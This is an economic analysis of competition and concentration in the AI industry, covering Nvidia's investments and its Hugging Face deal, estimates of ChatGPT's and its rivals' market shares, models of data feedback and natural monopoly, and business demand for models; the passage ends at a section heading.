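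But Nvidia has good reasons to want many model makers. If one laboratory bought most of its chips, it could demand lower prices or follow Google and design its own. Ten competing laboratories would each have less bargaining power, and each would need chips for its own training runs. Total demand for chips also matters more to Nvidia than which laboratory wins, which is partly why its share price fell in January 2025, when investors thought DeepSeek's cheap models would need fewer chips.

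Nvidia spends heavily to make sure it keeps many customers. It has invested in OpenAI and Anthropic. In November 2025 it agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, which committed to buy $30 billion of computing power from Microsoft that runs on Nvidia's chips. In August 2026 Nvidia announced a $6 billion deal with Poolside, a start-up that makes models for programming, to support open AI development in the United States (Mint's *What would Jensen Huang’s Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI* (2026)). JPMorgan calculates that investments and acquisitions took 58% of Nvidia's operating cash flow over three quarters.

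This money helps more companies survive, but it also makes them depend on the same backer. If Nvidia cut its investments, several of these companies could run short of money at once. Moving to Google's TPUs is also risky, because Google sells a competing model, Gemini. Anthropic reduces its dependence on any one supplier by using four kinds of chip, including Nvidia's, Google's and Amazon's. For a smaller laboratory, Nvidia may be the safer supplier even at a higher price, since selling models is only a small part of Nvidia's business.

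### The Hugging Face purchase

In September 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face, the main website where developers publish and download open-weight models, for $12.93 billion. More than 18 million people and 200,000 companies use the site and have shared at least 3 million models there, according to UA.News' *US Justice Department reviews Nvidia’s $12.9 billion deal with Hugging Face*. Open-weight models suit Nvidia because each company that runs one must buy or rent chips.

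Nvidia could steer these developers away from rival chipmakers by making its own chips the default for running a model, or by giving rivals' software less support. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has promised that the site will stay open to other companies' chips and that nobody will need Nvidia's to use it, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Edges Down On DOJ Interest*. Whether that promise holds may depend on who runs the company. Huang resigned on 12 November after reports about his personal relationships, and the board reinstated him on 23 November.

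The Department of Justice has asked whether the purchase would give Nvidia control of a fundamental distribution point for AI, and how Nvidia might use it to harm rivals, according to two people familiar with the matter cited in the report carried by NDTV. A wider investigation of Nvidia, which began under President Biden, is also under way and includes its purchases of Run:ai and SchedMD, whose software helps manage AI chips and supercomputers. Neither inquiry has led to a lawsuit.

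Nvidia expects to complete its purchase of Hugging Face in the first half of 2027. Hugging Face would probably give Nvidia less control than CUDA does, because anyone can copy an open-weight model to another site if the model's licence allows it, and developers can download from two sites as easily as from one.

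## ChatGPT: the first mover among AI assistants

Most people encounter the companies that buy Nvidia's chips through AI assistants, programs that answer questions and carry out tasks in conversation. OpenAI released the best known, ChatGPT, on 30 November 2022, and about 100 million people were using it two months later. ChatGPT was the first chatbot that large numbers of people found useful, though people had been chatting with computer programs since the 1960s and Meta had put a chatbot on the web that August. Golder and Tellis might have called ChatGPT an early leader rather than a pioneer, and in their data early leaders did much better than pioneers.

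This section counts the firms that offer assistants to consumers. In March 2023, Google released Bard, which it later renamed Gemini, and Anthropic released Claude. ChatGPT now has 1.2 billion weekly users, about 200 million of whom started in the past two months, according to an OpenAI executive quoted in Infostart's *Szoros a verseny, ott liheg a Google nyakában a ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI is preparing to list its shares, so it has a reason to publish flattering numbers.

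### How large ChatGPT's share is

Estimates of ChatGPT's share run from 45% to more than 80%, mostly because researchers count different things.

Sensor Tower's *State of AI 2026 Report* (2026) counts the people who use each assistant in a month, in an app or on the web. By this measure, ChatGPT's share fell from 65.3% in December 2024 to 46.4% in May 2026, according to Business Standard. Gemini's rose from 18.2% to 27.7%. Claude's rose from 3% in December 2025 to 10.3% in May 2026.

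In December 2024, ChatGPT and Gemini alone contributed 4,595 points to the HHI, and the rest of the market could have added at most about 270. The shares of all eight assistants in the May figures give an HHI of about 3,060. Concentration has fallen by at least a third, but it is still far above the American threshold of 1,800.

A person who uses two assistants counts twice in these shares. Suppose 100 people use ChatGPT and 50 of them also start using Gemini. ChatGPT's share drops from 100% to 67%, although nobody has stopped using it. Something similar seems to have happened in early 2026, when ChatGPT gained about 60 million users but its share fell by more than 6 points.

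Other companies count activity instead of people. Similarweb estimates that ChatGPT received 56.4% of visits to AI assistants' websites in September 2026, Gemini 25% and Claude 9.6%, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT y Gemini dominan como los asistentes de IA más usados* (2026). Graphite, a marketing agency, adds Similarweb's estimates for mobile apps and counts sessions, meaning each time someone opens the site or app. ChatGPT had 81.4% of sessions across six assistants between July and September, Claude 6.8% and Gemini 5%, according to *ChatGPT покрыл 81,4% трафика ИИ-ассистентов* (2026).

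Other measures are narrower. Kantrowitz (2026), in *New Data*, published estimates by the research firm Apptopia of how many Americans use each assistant's mobile app daily. Statcounter (2026) measures how often people click from an assistant to another website.

| What is counted | Period | ChatGPT | Gemini | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily app users in the United States (Apptopia) | January 2026 | 45.3% | 25.1% | 2,900 to 3,100 |
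| Monthly users, app and web (Sensor Tower) | May 2026 | 46.4% | 27.7% | 3,060 |
| Website visits (Similarweb) | September 2026 | 56.4% | 25.0% | 3,920 |
| Clicks to other websites (Statcounter) | April 2026 | Just under 77% | 9% | 6,100 |
| Sessions, web and mobile app (Graphite) | July to September 2026 | 81.4% | 5.0% | 6,720 |

Someone who opens ChatGPT nine times a day and Gemini once counts as one user of each, but ChatGPT gets 90% of that person's sessions. Apps account for most of the difference between the Similarweb and Graphite figures. In September, ChatGPT had 61.35 billion sessions in total and its website had 5.9 billion visits, so about nine in ten sessions took place in its mobile app.

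Graphite probably undercounts Gemini. Its totals and Sensor Tower's user numbers imply about 55 sessions a month for each ChatGPT user and only six for each Gemini user. The gap in time spent is much smaller. *State of AI 2026* (Huang, 2026) gives Sensor Tower's estimates as about 215 minutes a month for a ChatGPT user, 100 for a Gemini user and 120 for a Claude user. Android owners can open Gemini on top of another app, and a count of app sessions may miss this. If the averages in minutes hold for all users, ChatGPT has about 71% of the time people spend on these three assistants, which seems a more believable measure of its lead than 81%.

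Each count also leaves something out. Graphite's excludes desktop apps, Microsoft's Copilot and Meta AI. The company also sells services that help companies get noticed by search engines and AI assistants, according to Search Engine Journal's *Report Puts AI At 76B Monthly Sessions, Drops Search Engine Comparison*. American figures cover a small part of the market, since the United States accounts for only 8.8% of the sessions Graphite counts. None of the published shares lists Doubao, a Chinese assistant with more monthly iPhone users than Gemini.

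It is clearer that ChatGPT's share has fallen than how large it is now. Its share of clicks to other websites fell from over 84% to below 77% in a year, and its share of web visits was 71.8% in October 2025. Graphite's growth rates imply that ChatGPT's share of sessions was about 89% a year ago. But the decline may have stopped on the web, where ChatGPT's share rose from 53.7% in April to 56.4% in September, according to Xataka's *ChatGPT sigue siendo el rey, pero ya no es tan intocable*.

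### What could keep ChatGPT ahead

ChatGPT's most obvious advantage is that people know its name and are used to it. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) surveyed AI chatbot users in late 2025, mostly recruited through Reddit and professional networks. Of the 139 people who rated ChatGPT, 100 had used it before any other assistant. They gave it an average of 4.16 out of 5, while the other 39, who had started with a different assistant, gave it 2.82. The researchers think people become attached to the first assistant they learn, but some of the 39 may simply have liked their first assistant better.

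Some people broke the habit of using ChatGPT when they had a strong reason to leave. In late February 2026, OpenAI agreed to work with the US Department of War. Anthropic had refused to let the department use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In the week of 9 March, Americans uninstalled ChatGPT at about three times the usual rate, and Claude had more American downloads than ChatGPT on each of the first five days of March, according to Business Standard. ChatGPT has led in daily downloads since those five days, but by a smaller margin than before. Claude's share of American users rose from 5% in December to nearly 14% in May. Anthropic was also spending heavily on advertising, so the dispute explains only part of Claude's gains.

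Habit doesn't let OpenAI charge whatever it likes either. When Awan and colleagues asked 69 paying ChatGPT users what they would do if the price rose by 25%, 44% said they would keep their plan and 20% said they would switch to a competitor. The rest said they would move to a cheaper plan or stop using AI. Their actual choices might differ from their survey answers.

Stored memory could tie users to ChatGPT more strongly. ChatGPT can store facts about a user, such as a nut allergy or the members of a project team, and draw on earlier conversations. Someone who switches to another assistant has to explain all this again. Memory is a switching cost rather than a network effect, because the information ChatGPT stores about one person doesn't make it more useful to anyone else. Memory may help OpenAI keep its users, but it doesn't help ChatGPT attract people who have never used an assistant.

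In the survey by Awan and colleagues, 19 of 159 requests for improvements were for long-term memory, but there is little evidence yet on whether memory keeps users from leaving. The researchers call switching costs negligible, but they infer this from how many people use several assistants and did not ask about stored memories. Users can also take some of their history with them, since OpenAI lets them download their chats and Anthropic offers a way to import memories from other assistants. However, three years of conversations are harder to move in a form that another assistant can use well than a page of facts about the user.

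OpenAI has also tried to build something like the applications barrier that protected Windows. Its first attempt, called plugins, lasted only about a year. Since October 2025, other companies have been able to offer apps inside ChatGPT, so a user can look for a hotel on Booking.com or design a poster with Canva without leaving the conversation. But OpenAI built this system on the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that Anthropic created and other assistants support, so developers can reuse much of their work elsewhere. Users can also go directly to Booking.com's own website.

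Advertising might give OpenAI money that smaller rivals lack. OpenAI began testing adverts in early 2026, and about 26% of ChatGPT's responses now contain one, according to Similarweb's *AI Search Stats 2026*. People click on 0.5% of these adverts, according to Salience, a marketing agency that summarised Similarweb's findings. If advertisers paid $2 a click, 1,000 adverts would earn OpenAI $10. ChatGPT has so many users that this could still pay for a lot of free use.

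Adverts can also drive people away. The rate at which users abandoned ChatGPT rose from 12.7% in January to 14.5% in April, as adverts were arriving in the United States. The military agreement came in the same months, so the adverts may not be the cause. Anthropic used the Super Bowl to promote Claude as a chatbot without adverts. Google has a far larger advertising business than OpenAI, so if advertising income decided which assistant won, it would probably favour Gemini.

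### Learning from users

OpenAI learns from conversations what people ask and which answers satisfy them, so ChatGPT could benefit from a data feedback loop. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) presents a formal model of how such a loop would work among AI companies.

In the model, several firms compete, each with a stock of data and a level of capability. A firm with a more capable AI gets a larger share of use, which gives it more data. It combines its data with computing power to improve its AI, and the cycle repeats. Old data gradually loses value because people's questions change. A separate force narrows the gaps between the firms' capabilities.

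Suppose one firm gets 1% ahead. Its share of use rises by θ·(1 − 1/N) percent, where N is the number of firms and θ measures how readily users move to a better model. Zhang and Zhang assume four firms and set θ at 2.5, so the share rises by about 1.9%. Once the firm's stock of data has adjusted, it is 1.9% larger too. Each extra 1% of data speeds up the growth of capability by γ·(1 − α), where γ measures economies of scale and 1 − α is the weight of data relative to computing power. With γ at 1.3 and α at 0.35, this comes to about 0.85. The lead keeps growing, and the market tips, if the combined effect is larger than δ, the strength of the force that pulls firms back together:

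θ·(1 − 1/N)·γ·(1 − α) > δ

With δ at 0.6, the left side is about 1.6, so the market tips.

This is a simplified version of the published condition, which also multiplies the left side by the ratio of new data to data lost. Zhang and Zhang say that the market tips when use produces data fast enough compared with the rate at which data goes out of date. But when the stock of data is steady, gains equal losses, so the ratio is 1 and has no effect. Zhang and Zhang also describe their standard case as stable, while their condition implies that it tips. The exact threshold is therefore unreliable.

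The general mechanism is still worth taking seriously, partly because it changes the effect of easy switching. When users can switch easily, a late entrant with a better product can win, as Google did in search. But if data feedback is strong, easy switching also lets a firm that is slightly ahead collect most of the data and widen its lead.

Whether this happens depends on how valuable usage data is, and Zhang and Zhang assume it is very valuable. A γ of 1.3 means that doubling both data and computing power multiplies a firm's output of new capability by about 2.5. They chose their parameter values to match broad facts about the industry rather than estimating them from any firm's usage records. In their equations, firms also get data only from their own users. In reality, a firm can also train its model on examples written by paid experts or on a rival's answers (called distillation).

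Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how much an assistant improves as it gains users. The closest comparison is with search, where each doubling of Bing's data raised its click-through rate by less than half a percentage point. If assistants are similar, Gemini and Claude, with hundreds of millions of users each, may already have most of the improvement that users can bring.

The survey offers some indirect evidence. Claude scored 3.80 for satisfaction, and ChatGPT and DeepSeek both scored 3.78. More than half of DeepSeek's users in the survey had used it for under six months, so it evidently satisfied people without years of popularity. Gemini had more users than Claude or DeepSeek but scored only 3.51. These averages come from small groups of different people, and rivals' spending on research could hide a weak data advantage. Still, the scores make it hard to believe that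 OpenAI's data has given it a large and growing lead in quality.

Usage data may matter more in tasks where the firm can see whether an answer worked. A programmer who runs code and pastes back the error message gives the firm a much clearer signal than someone who reads a poem and closes the window.

### Google's products and Apple's Siri

Distribution has reduced ChatGPT's share more than any other factor. Google has put Gemini into Search, Gmail, Docs and Android, so people come across it without looking for an assistant. Gemini's monthly users rose from 285 million in May 2025 to 662 million a year later. Similarweb estimates that Gemini took most of the share of web visits that ChatGPT lost over that period.

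About 81% of Gemini's users are on Android, compared with 70% of ChatGPT's, according to Sensor Tower figures in Business Standard. If these percentages hold for all users, Gemini has 69% as many users as ChatGPT on Android, but only 38% as many elsewhere. If it also had 38% as many on Android, it would have about 420 million users instead of 662 million. The difference is a rough estimate of how many users Gemini gains from Android, because Android and iPhone owners also differ in income and country.

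Gemini has also done well on iPhones, which Google does not control. It was the second most downloaded assistant there between January and May 2026, after ChatGPT, and its monthly iPhone users grew more than ninefold in a year. Much of Gemini's growth followed the release of a better model, Gemini 3, in late 2025. Microsoft's Copilot shows that distribution isn't enough without a product people want. It comes with Windows and Office, yet it has only 1.6% of users in Sensor Tower's figures, although these may miss people who use it inside Office.

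Google also reached an agreement with Apple. In January 2026 the companies announced that Apple would base its next generation of models on Gemini for several years, including the models behind a new version of its assistant, Siri. Bloomberg had reported two months earlier that Apple would pay Google about $1 billion a year. For search, Google pays Apple far more than that.

Under the agreement, Apple pays Google because Apple keeps the customer. iPhone owners will talk to Siri, and Apple said it would keep running its AI features on its own devices and private servers. Google probably won't gain regular users from the deal, store their memories or show them adverts. The market shares above don't count a question to Siri as use of Gemini, even though the answer may come from a model Google developed. The agreement could therefore leave the number of competing assistants unchanged while reducing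 the number of independent models behind them.

It is also a setback for OpenAI, because Siri has been able to pass difficult questions to ChatGPT since December 2024. Apple introduced the new Siri too recently for Sensor Tower's May figures to show whether it draws people away from ChatGPT. The search judgment stops Google from making exclusive deals for the Gemini app, but Apple could still choose on its own to send people to only one assistant.

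### How many people use more than one assistant

Estimates of multi-homing differ even more than estimates of market share. According to Kantrowitz, Apptopia found that 20% of chatbot users used at least two apps at the end of 2025, up from 5% two years earlier. In the survey by Awan and colleagues from the same months, 82.4% of the 170 people who gave complete answers used two or more assistants, and 53% used three or more.

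The survey reached an unusual group: many respondents were programmers or students, and nearly 80% used AI daily or almost daily. It also counted any assistant a person had actively used in the past six months, on any device. For example, if someone has the ChatGPT app, opens Gemini in a browser at work and used Claude for a week in August, the survey would count three assistants, while a count of phone apps would probably include only one.

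Similarweb data reported by Salience suggest that the lower estimate is closer for the public as a whole. The data show 494 million people using ChatGPT, 310 million using Gemini and 86 million using Claude, with 29 million using all three. That means a third of Claude's users also use both of the other assistants, compared with 6% of ChatGPT's.

The three totals add up to 890 million, but Similarweb counts only 655 million visitors to all AI chatbots in an average month. If both sets of figures cover the same period, at least 200 million people, or about 30%, must have used two or more assistants. The share would be lower if the user totals come from later in the year, when more people were using chatbots.

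When network effects were strong in the tipping model (b = 4), both products survived only if more than 35% of people used both, so it would matter a great deal whether the true share is 20% or 82%. But network effects among assistants are weak, since ChatGPT doesn't give a student better answers when her friends use it too. The market can therefore support several assistants even if the lower estimate is right.

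Multi-homing matters more because it lets people discover the alternatives. Few of the Google users in the search experiment chose Bing until someone paid them to try it, whereas anyone with two assistants can put the same question to both. Some people already seem to be looking for something better, since the Claude users in the survey who used more assistants tended to be less satisfied with Claude. Easy comparison helps a good newcomer win customers from ChatGPT. But if usage data proved as valuable as Zhang and Zhang assume, easy comparison would also help whichever assistant was slightly ahead extend its lead.

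## Models sold to businesses: high fixed costs and frequent changes of leader

The laboratories behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini also sell their models to businesses. A bank, for example, can connect its website to a model through an API to draft replies to customers. The bank pays by the token, a fragment of text about as long as a syllable or a short word. This section counts the firms that train models and sell businesses access to them. The leader has changed often, but training a model is so expensive that the market may not support many of them for long.

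### The case for natural monopoly

Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, argue that rising training costs make the market increasingly prone to natural monopoly. Training is a large fixed cost and each answer adds little to it, but a laboratory also pays to adapt a model to each kind of job, such as summarising medical records. In November 2024 OpenAI charged $1 for 100,000 tokens of output from its GPT-4o model, a price probably close to what it paid for the computing.

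Foundation models also have economies of scope, which are savings from using one asset to make several products. The same model can plan a holiday, correct an essay and find a mistake in a program. A laboratory that has trained one can enter each of these markets cheaply, while a company that sells only holiday planning would have to recover the whole cost of training its own model from that one product.

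The fixed cost has grown quickly. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that spending on computing for frontier models roughly tripled every year for 15 years. They put the computing cost of Google's Gemini Ultra, released in 2023, at $130 million, but that figure is uncertain, since an earlier version of their paper implied about $470 million. If the cost kept tripling every year from $130 million, a model in 2030 would need almost $300 billion of computing. Korinek and Vipra expect the growth to slow eventually, because no industry can outgrow the rest of the economy forever.

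A newcomer also has to obtain scarce inputs:

- Computing power is limited by the supply of chips, most of which come from Nvidia.
- Good training data is harder to get than it was. By 2024, 79% of American news sites had blocked OpenAI from copying their pages. Google and Meta can train on data from their own services.
- Experienced researchers prefer to work where they can use the most chips, so a new laboratory has to pay them extra to leave an established one.

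A laboratory can get round part of the data shortage by having models generate training text, but this takes more computing power.

### How many firms can break even

An invented example shows how a fixed cost limits the number of firms. Suppose every laboratory must spend $1 billion a year to keep a competitive model, and customers' payments leave $10 billion a year after the cost of answering their questions. Ten equal laboratories can then break even. Now let the fixed cost triple each year while the money available doubles:

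| Year | Fixed cost per laboratory | Available to cover fixed costs | Laboratories that can break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 billion | $10 billion | 10 |
| 2 | $3 billion | $20 billion | 6 |
| 3 | $9 billion | $40 billion | 4 |
| 4 | $27 billion | $80 billion | 2 |

The market is eight times as large in the fourth year as in the first, but it supports only two laboratories. If the available money had tripled each year, as the investment each laboratory needs did, the market would still support ten. Korinek and Vipra say it is unclear which will grow faster, the investment a laboratory needs or the profits it can expect.

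Competition also affects the result, because it reduces what is left to cover fixed costs. Suppose customers spend $80 billion in the third year, and half remains after the laboratories pay for computing. If a price war cuts the remaining share from half to a tenth, only $8 billion is left, which is less than the fixed cost of one laboratory. In the extreme case, which economists call Bertrand competition, sellers of identical products undercut one another until the price just covers the cost of one more unit. Several laboratories can survive in the long run only if customers see enough difference between their models to pay more than that cost.

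A laboratory that loses money does not leave the market immediately. The money it spent on training a model is already gone, so it will keep selling the model as long as the price covers the cost of answering questions. It gets into trouble when it can't raise money for the next model, which has already happened to some laboratories. In March 2024 Microsoft hired the founders and most of the staff of Inflection AI and paid the company $650 million to license its technology. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, and Google with Character.ai. Korinek and Vipra think the rising cost of competing played an important part in all three deals.

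### From one leader to several

When Korinek and Vipra circulated the first draft of *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* in September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model. By the time they presented the paper in April 2024, Google had caught up. GPT-4 scored 90.1% on a widely used test of knowledge, Google's Gemini Ultra scored 90.0%, and the next model, from the French company Mistral, scored 81.2%. Korinek and Vipra expected fierce competition behind the two leaders but were unsure whether any newcomer could match them.

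By November 2024, 16 laboratories had models that ranked above the original GPT-4 on a website where users compare two anonymous answers and pick the better one. OpenAI's best model would beat the fourth-placed model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, only about 58% of the time. xAI, which Elon Musk had founded 20 months earlier, was in third place. Some of the 16 had also released open-weight models, which other companies could build on without paying to train their own from scratch.

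OpenAI lost its technical lead much faster than it lost its customers. It had about 39% of spending on generative AI in 2023, and Microsoft, whose products used OpenAI's models, had another 30%. These shares add 2,421 points to the HHI if the two firms are counted separately, or 4,761 if the combined 69% is counted as OpenAI's.

The technical lead among frontier models changed 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, or about once every seven weeks, by Epoch AI's count. Before that, GPT-4 had led for roughly a year.

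### What developers use and what they pay

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) has the most detailed evidence on which AI models businesses use. It combines data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can reach hundreds of models through one connection, with records of business customers from Microsoft's Azure cloud.

OpenRouter covers almost every model that businesses can buy, but its customers are mostly app developers, many of them at start-ups. About half of recent use was for programming. It leaves out most businesses that buy directly from a laboratory or through a cloud company. It handled over 100 trillion tokens in 2025, while Azure handled 100 trillion in a single quarter.

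The leading firm on OpenRouter changed several times in 2025. Anthropic's share of tokens peaked at about 50% early in the year, Google's passed 40% around the middle, and xAI overtook both after releasing a programming model, Grok Code Fast 1, in late August. Individual models lost their places even faster. The ten most used models in December had about 60% of the market, and none of them had existed in February.

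The number of companies with models on OpenRouter rose from 43 to 85 during the year, but nearly all the newcomers offered open-weight models. The number of companies that kept their models closed stayed at ten from April onwards. Companies willing to give their models away could therefore enter easily, but entry was apparently much harder for those that wanted to be the only seller of their model.

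According to Demirer and colleagues, the price of the cheapest model as capable as GPT-4 fell by a factor of about 1,000 in two years, so text that had cost $30 to read would cost 3 cents. But the average price developers paid hardly changed during 2025, because they kept moving to better models. Labs with closed models rarely cut the price of an existing model, and usually competed by releasing a better one at about the same price.

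Falling prices shrink the market's revenue unless people buy enough more to make up for them. A 10% price cut raises revenue only if sales grow by more than about 11%. Demirer and colleagues estimated this response by comparing companies that host the same open-weight model. Their preferred estimate is an elasticity of 1.11, so a host that cuts its price by 10% sells about 12% more tokens and takes in about 1% more revenue. Some of the response comes from OpenRouter's software, which automatically sends requests to cheaper hosts.

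This estimate describes customers moving between hosts. Total demand for AI should respond less to price, because a general price cut gives nobody a reason to switch hosts. In the short run, lower prices probably reduce the total revenue available to pay for training. Over several years they could increase it, since businesses need time to find uses for cheap AI.

The estimate is also surprisingly low. If customers saw the hosts as interchangeable, a host could win nearly all of their business with even a small discount. Hosts differ in speed and reliability, and some customers may not bother to compare them. If sellers of the same model face such limited price competition, laboratories selling different models probably face less.

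### Which releases take customers from rivals

A laboratory that sells to businesses can lose share to a rival's new model without losing any customers to it, just as ChatGPT's share fell in early 2026 even as it gained users. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, looked for this effect by tracking daily use on OpenRouter around three releases. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of its own Claude 3.5 Sonnet dropped immediately, while use of rival models barely moved. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fast and cheap model, gained users rapidly without an obvious fall in the use of other models. Gemini 2.5 Pro seemed to follow the same pattern, though developers could then use only a free version with strict limits.

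Demirer and colleagues, including Fradkin, later extended this work and found that Grok Code Fast 1 also gained a large share with little visible effect on other leading models. It was free in a popular programming app at the time, so some of its users may have been unwilling to pay for any model. Their account of Gemini 2.5 Pro is less clear-cut than the original one, because use of two rival models stopped growing as Gemini's use rose.

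These comparisons can't rule out coincidence. If a large app happened to join OpenRouter in the week a model was released, the app's users would look like new demand created by the model. The comparisons also cover only a few weeks around each release, so they would miss customers who might have chosen Claude next year but choose Gemini instead.

Still, the results suggest that customers do not treat the models as interchangeable. In early 2025 Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost $3 per million tokens of input, while Gemini 2.5 Pro cost $1.25 and scored higher on a programming test, 72.9% to 60.4%. Yet programmers on OpenRouter used Claude more. They may have valued something the test didn't measure, or stayed with Claude because their tools worked well with it. Either reason would let Anthropic charge more than the cost of answering a question and put the difference towards its next model.

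Different models also lead in different kinds of work. On OpenRouter in 2025, Demirer and colleagues found HHIs of 3,000 to 5,000 in many categories, including programming and health, and close to 8,000 in translation. The HHI for all uses combined was much lower. Several firms can therefore do well in the overall market while a customer with a particular job has only two or three serious choices.

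### How many suppliers a business has

Using several models could make it easier for a business to leave any one of them. In the Azure data, the share of customers using more than one model in a month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to nearly 50% in mid-2025. But most of those customers did over 90% of their work with a single model. Demirer and colleagues conclude that firms were mainly experimenting.

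The Azure data are weak evidence about loyalty to one laboratory, because only OpenAI's models were widely used there at the time. A customer that used two models was usually using two OpenAI products, and the records would not show whether it also bought Claude elsewhere. The 2026 journal version of *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, by Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis, uses only OpenRouter data. Its abstract repeats the findings on entry, prices and turnover but doesn't mention the price elasticity or the reliance on one model.

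Ramp, an American company that provides payment cards and expense software to businesses, publishes a different measure, a monthly index based on its customers' spending. In October 2026, 44.8% of them paid Anthropic, 40.6% paid OpenAI and 6.3% paid xAI, now called SpaceXAI, according to *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026). Altogether, 56.8% paid for some AI. The Anthropic and OpenAI figures add up to 85.4%, so at least 28.6% of Ramp's customers, or half of those that bought any AI, paid both. Many businesses therefore already have an account with a second laboratory, even if they send it little work.

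These percentages measure the share of businesses, not of spending, and the top 1% of businesses provide 80% of OpenAI and Anthropic's revenue. The figures also leave out foreign companies and American businesses that don't use Ramp, and they may miss companies that buy Claude through their Amazon cloud bill.

Another common source of market share figures is Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that surveys business customers. Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, so it benefits if people think Anthropic is winning.

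Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, estimates that the HHI for sales of access to models fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026, as OpenAI's share dropped from 65% to 34%. The direction is believable, but the exact figures are unreliable because Du had no data on sales volumes and used a proxy for market share that the paper does not identify. Du also calls the market "moderately concentrated", using the old American threshold of 2,500 for high concentration. Under the current threshold of 1,800, it is still highly concentrated.

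### Lasting competition or a struggle to survive

Du concludes from the falling prices and HHI that the market is "self-correcting toward competitive equilibrium", which makes action by regulators less urgent. Korinek and Vipra describe how the same facts could come before a monopoly. Many online markets began with years of price cuts and heavy losses. Investors paid for the losses because they hoped to own the company that survived. When they stopped, one or a few firms were left and could raise prices.

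Low prices cannot settle this disagreement, because both accounts predict them. It would help to know whether laboratories are selling below cost. In 2024, Korinek and Vipra reported that prices barely covered the computing needed to answer questions. A comparison by Demirer and colleagues from late 2025 suggests that the laboratories then had more room. Open-weight models cost about 87% less than closed models with similar test scores. An independent host of an open-weight model has no training costs to recover and little reason to lose money on every answer, so its price is a rough guide to the cost of the computing. If a host can make money at 13 cents, a laboratory that charges $1 for a similar answer is probably not selling below the cost of producing it. (Closed models may need more computing than open ones with the same score, so the true margin could be a good deal smaller.)

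A laboratory's margin on its answers has to cover its next training run, so the growth of the market matters. The evidence on that growth has become less encouraging for the smaller laboratories. Demirer and colleagues cite Menlo's estimate that business spending on access to models rose from $3.5 billion to $8.4 billion in the first half of 2025. At that rate, spending would grow almost sixfold in a year, well above the threefold growth in training costs. But among Ramp's customers, spending on AI rose by only 1.65% in October 2026, which would be about 22% over a year. If training costs kept tripling while revenue grew that slowly, the number of laboratories the market could support would fall quickly. One month of data from one group of American businesses can't establish such a trend, and laboratories would probably slow their spending if revenue fell short.

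Prices are still falling too. Kharazian reports that the average price per token fell by 21% in a month, while spending on tokens rose by 2.1% at OpenAI and 0.5% at Anthropic. If the fall applied equally to both, each sold over a quarter more tokens for almost the same revenue. Businesses also keep paying for the best models. The top models from OpenAI and Anthropic take 69.5% of spending. A laboratory that saved money by letting its models fall behind the best ones would compete for the remaining 30%, where cheap open-weight models are strongest.

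SpaceXAI is the best recent evidence that a newcomer can still enter the market. The share of Ramp's customers paying it rose by 2.2 percentage points in October, and Kharazian expects a three-way race with OpenAI and Anthropic. But few newcomers could pay for as much computing power as SpaceXAI has. Its success shows that very rich companies can challenge the leaders, which protects customers less than a market that any good start-up could enter.

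The shifting shares therefore make it hard to believe that one firm is about to take the whole market, but they don't show that the market can keep supporting as many laboratories as it does today. A market with a few surviving laboratories fits the evidence better than one with a single winner or many competitors. Customers see real differences between models, so a price war need not eliminate all profit margins, but rising training costs make it increasingly hard for laboratories with few customers to survive.

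### Cloud companies and the power to cut off a rival

A laboratory's survival also depends on the companies above and below it in the supply chain. Cloud companies rent it computing power, invest in it and sell its models to their own customers. Google does all three for Anthropic, while also selling Gemini, which competes with Claude. Economists call it vertical integration when one company owns or controls several stages of production, as Google does.

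Integration can make AI cheaper. A cloud company that owns a laboratory can supply it with computing at cost, so customers don't pay two profit margins. Integration also creates a risk of foreclosure, where a company that controls something its rivals need refuses to supply it or offers worse terms. Korinek and Vipra warned in 2024 that Microsoft, which was then OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and was building its own models, could use its position to "strangle OpenAI". OpenAI also tried to limit its rivals' options, insisting in its October 2024 funding round that investors not invest in competing laboratories.

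Some of these ties have since loosened. Microsoft began selling Anthropic's models on Azure after the period that Demirer and colleagues studied, and Amazon and Google already sold them. A cloud company that sells several laboratories' models earns money whichever model a customer picks, so it has less reason to favour one laboratory. But if only one or two laboratories were left, customters might go to whichever cloud companies sold their models, and the laboratories would gain power over those companies.

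A laboratory can also cut off companies that build products on its models. Cursor makes a popular programming tool that lets users choose among models from several laboratories. On 28 August 2026, after SpaceX had bought Cursor, OpenAI said it intended to end Cursor's access to its models and proposed 12 November as the date. The purchase had made Cursor, an OpenAI customer, part of a competitor, because SpaceXAI sells its own models. Programming tools are an especially valuable way to reach customers, since engineering teams account for 72% of the AI spending that Ramp can assign to a department.

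OpenAI may have had ordinary reasons for its decision, such as preventing a competitor from training on its models' answers. But cutting off a rival can also be profitable. Suppose 100,000 programmers use OpenAI's models through Cursor, and each brings OpenAI $400 a year after costs. OpenAI would lose $40 million a year by leaving Cursor. If each programmer who moved to OpenAI's own tool brought in $1,000 a year after costs, OpenAI would gain overall if more than 40,000 moved.

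How many programmers would leave Cursor depends on which other models it can offer. With Claude, Gemini, Grok and several open-weight models still available, most could stay and choose another model. If OpenAI's model were the only good one, nearly all might have to leave, and Cursor could go out of business.

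## DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3: openly released rivals

A company that loses access to OpenAI's models can also turn to open-weight models, and many of the best ones come from China. DeepSeek, an affiliate of a Chinese hedge fund, published R1 in January 2025. Moonshot AI, a Beijing laboratory, released Kimi K3 in July 2026. Both models performed nearly as well as the best closed models of their day. This section counts the firms that train open-weight models separately from those that host them.

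### What investors learned from each release

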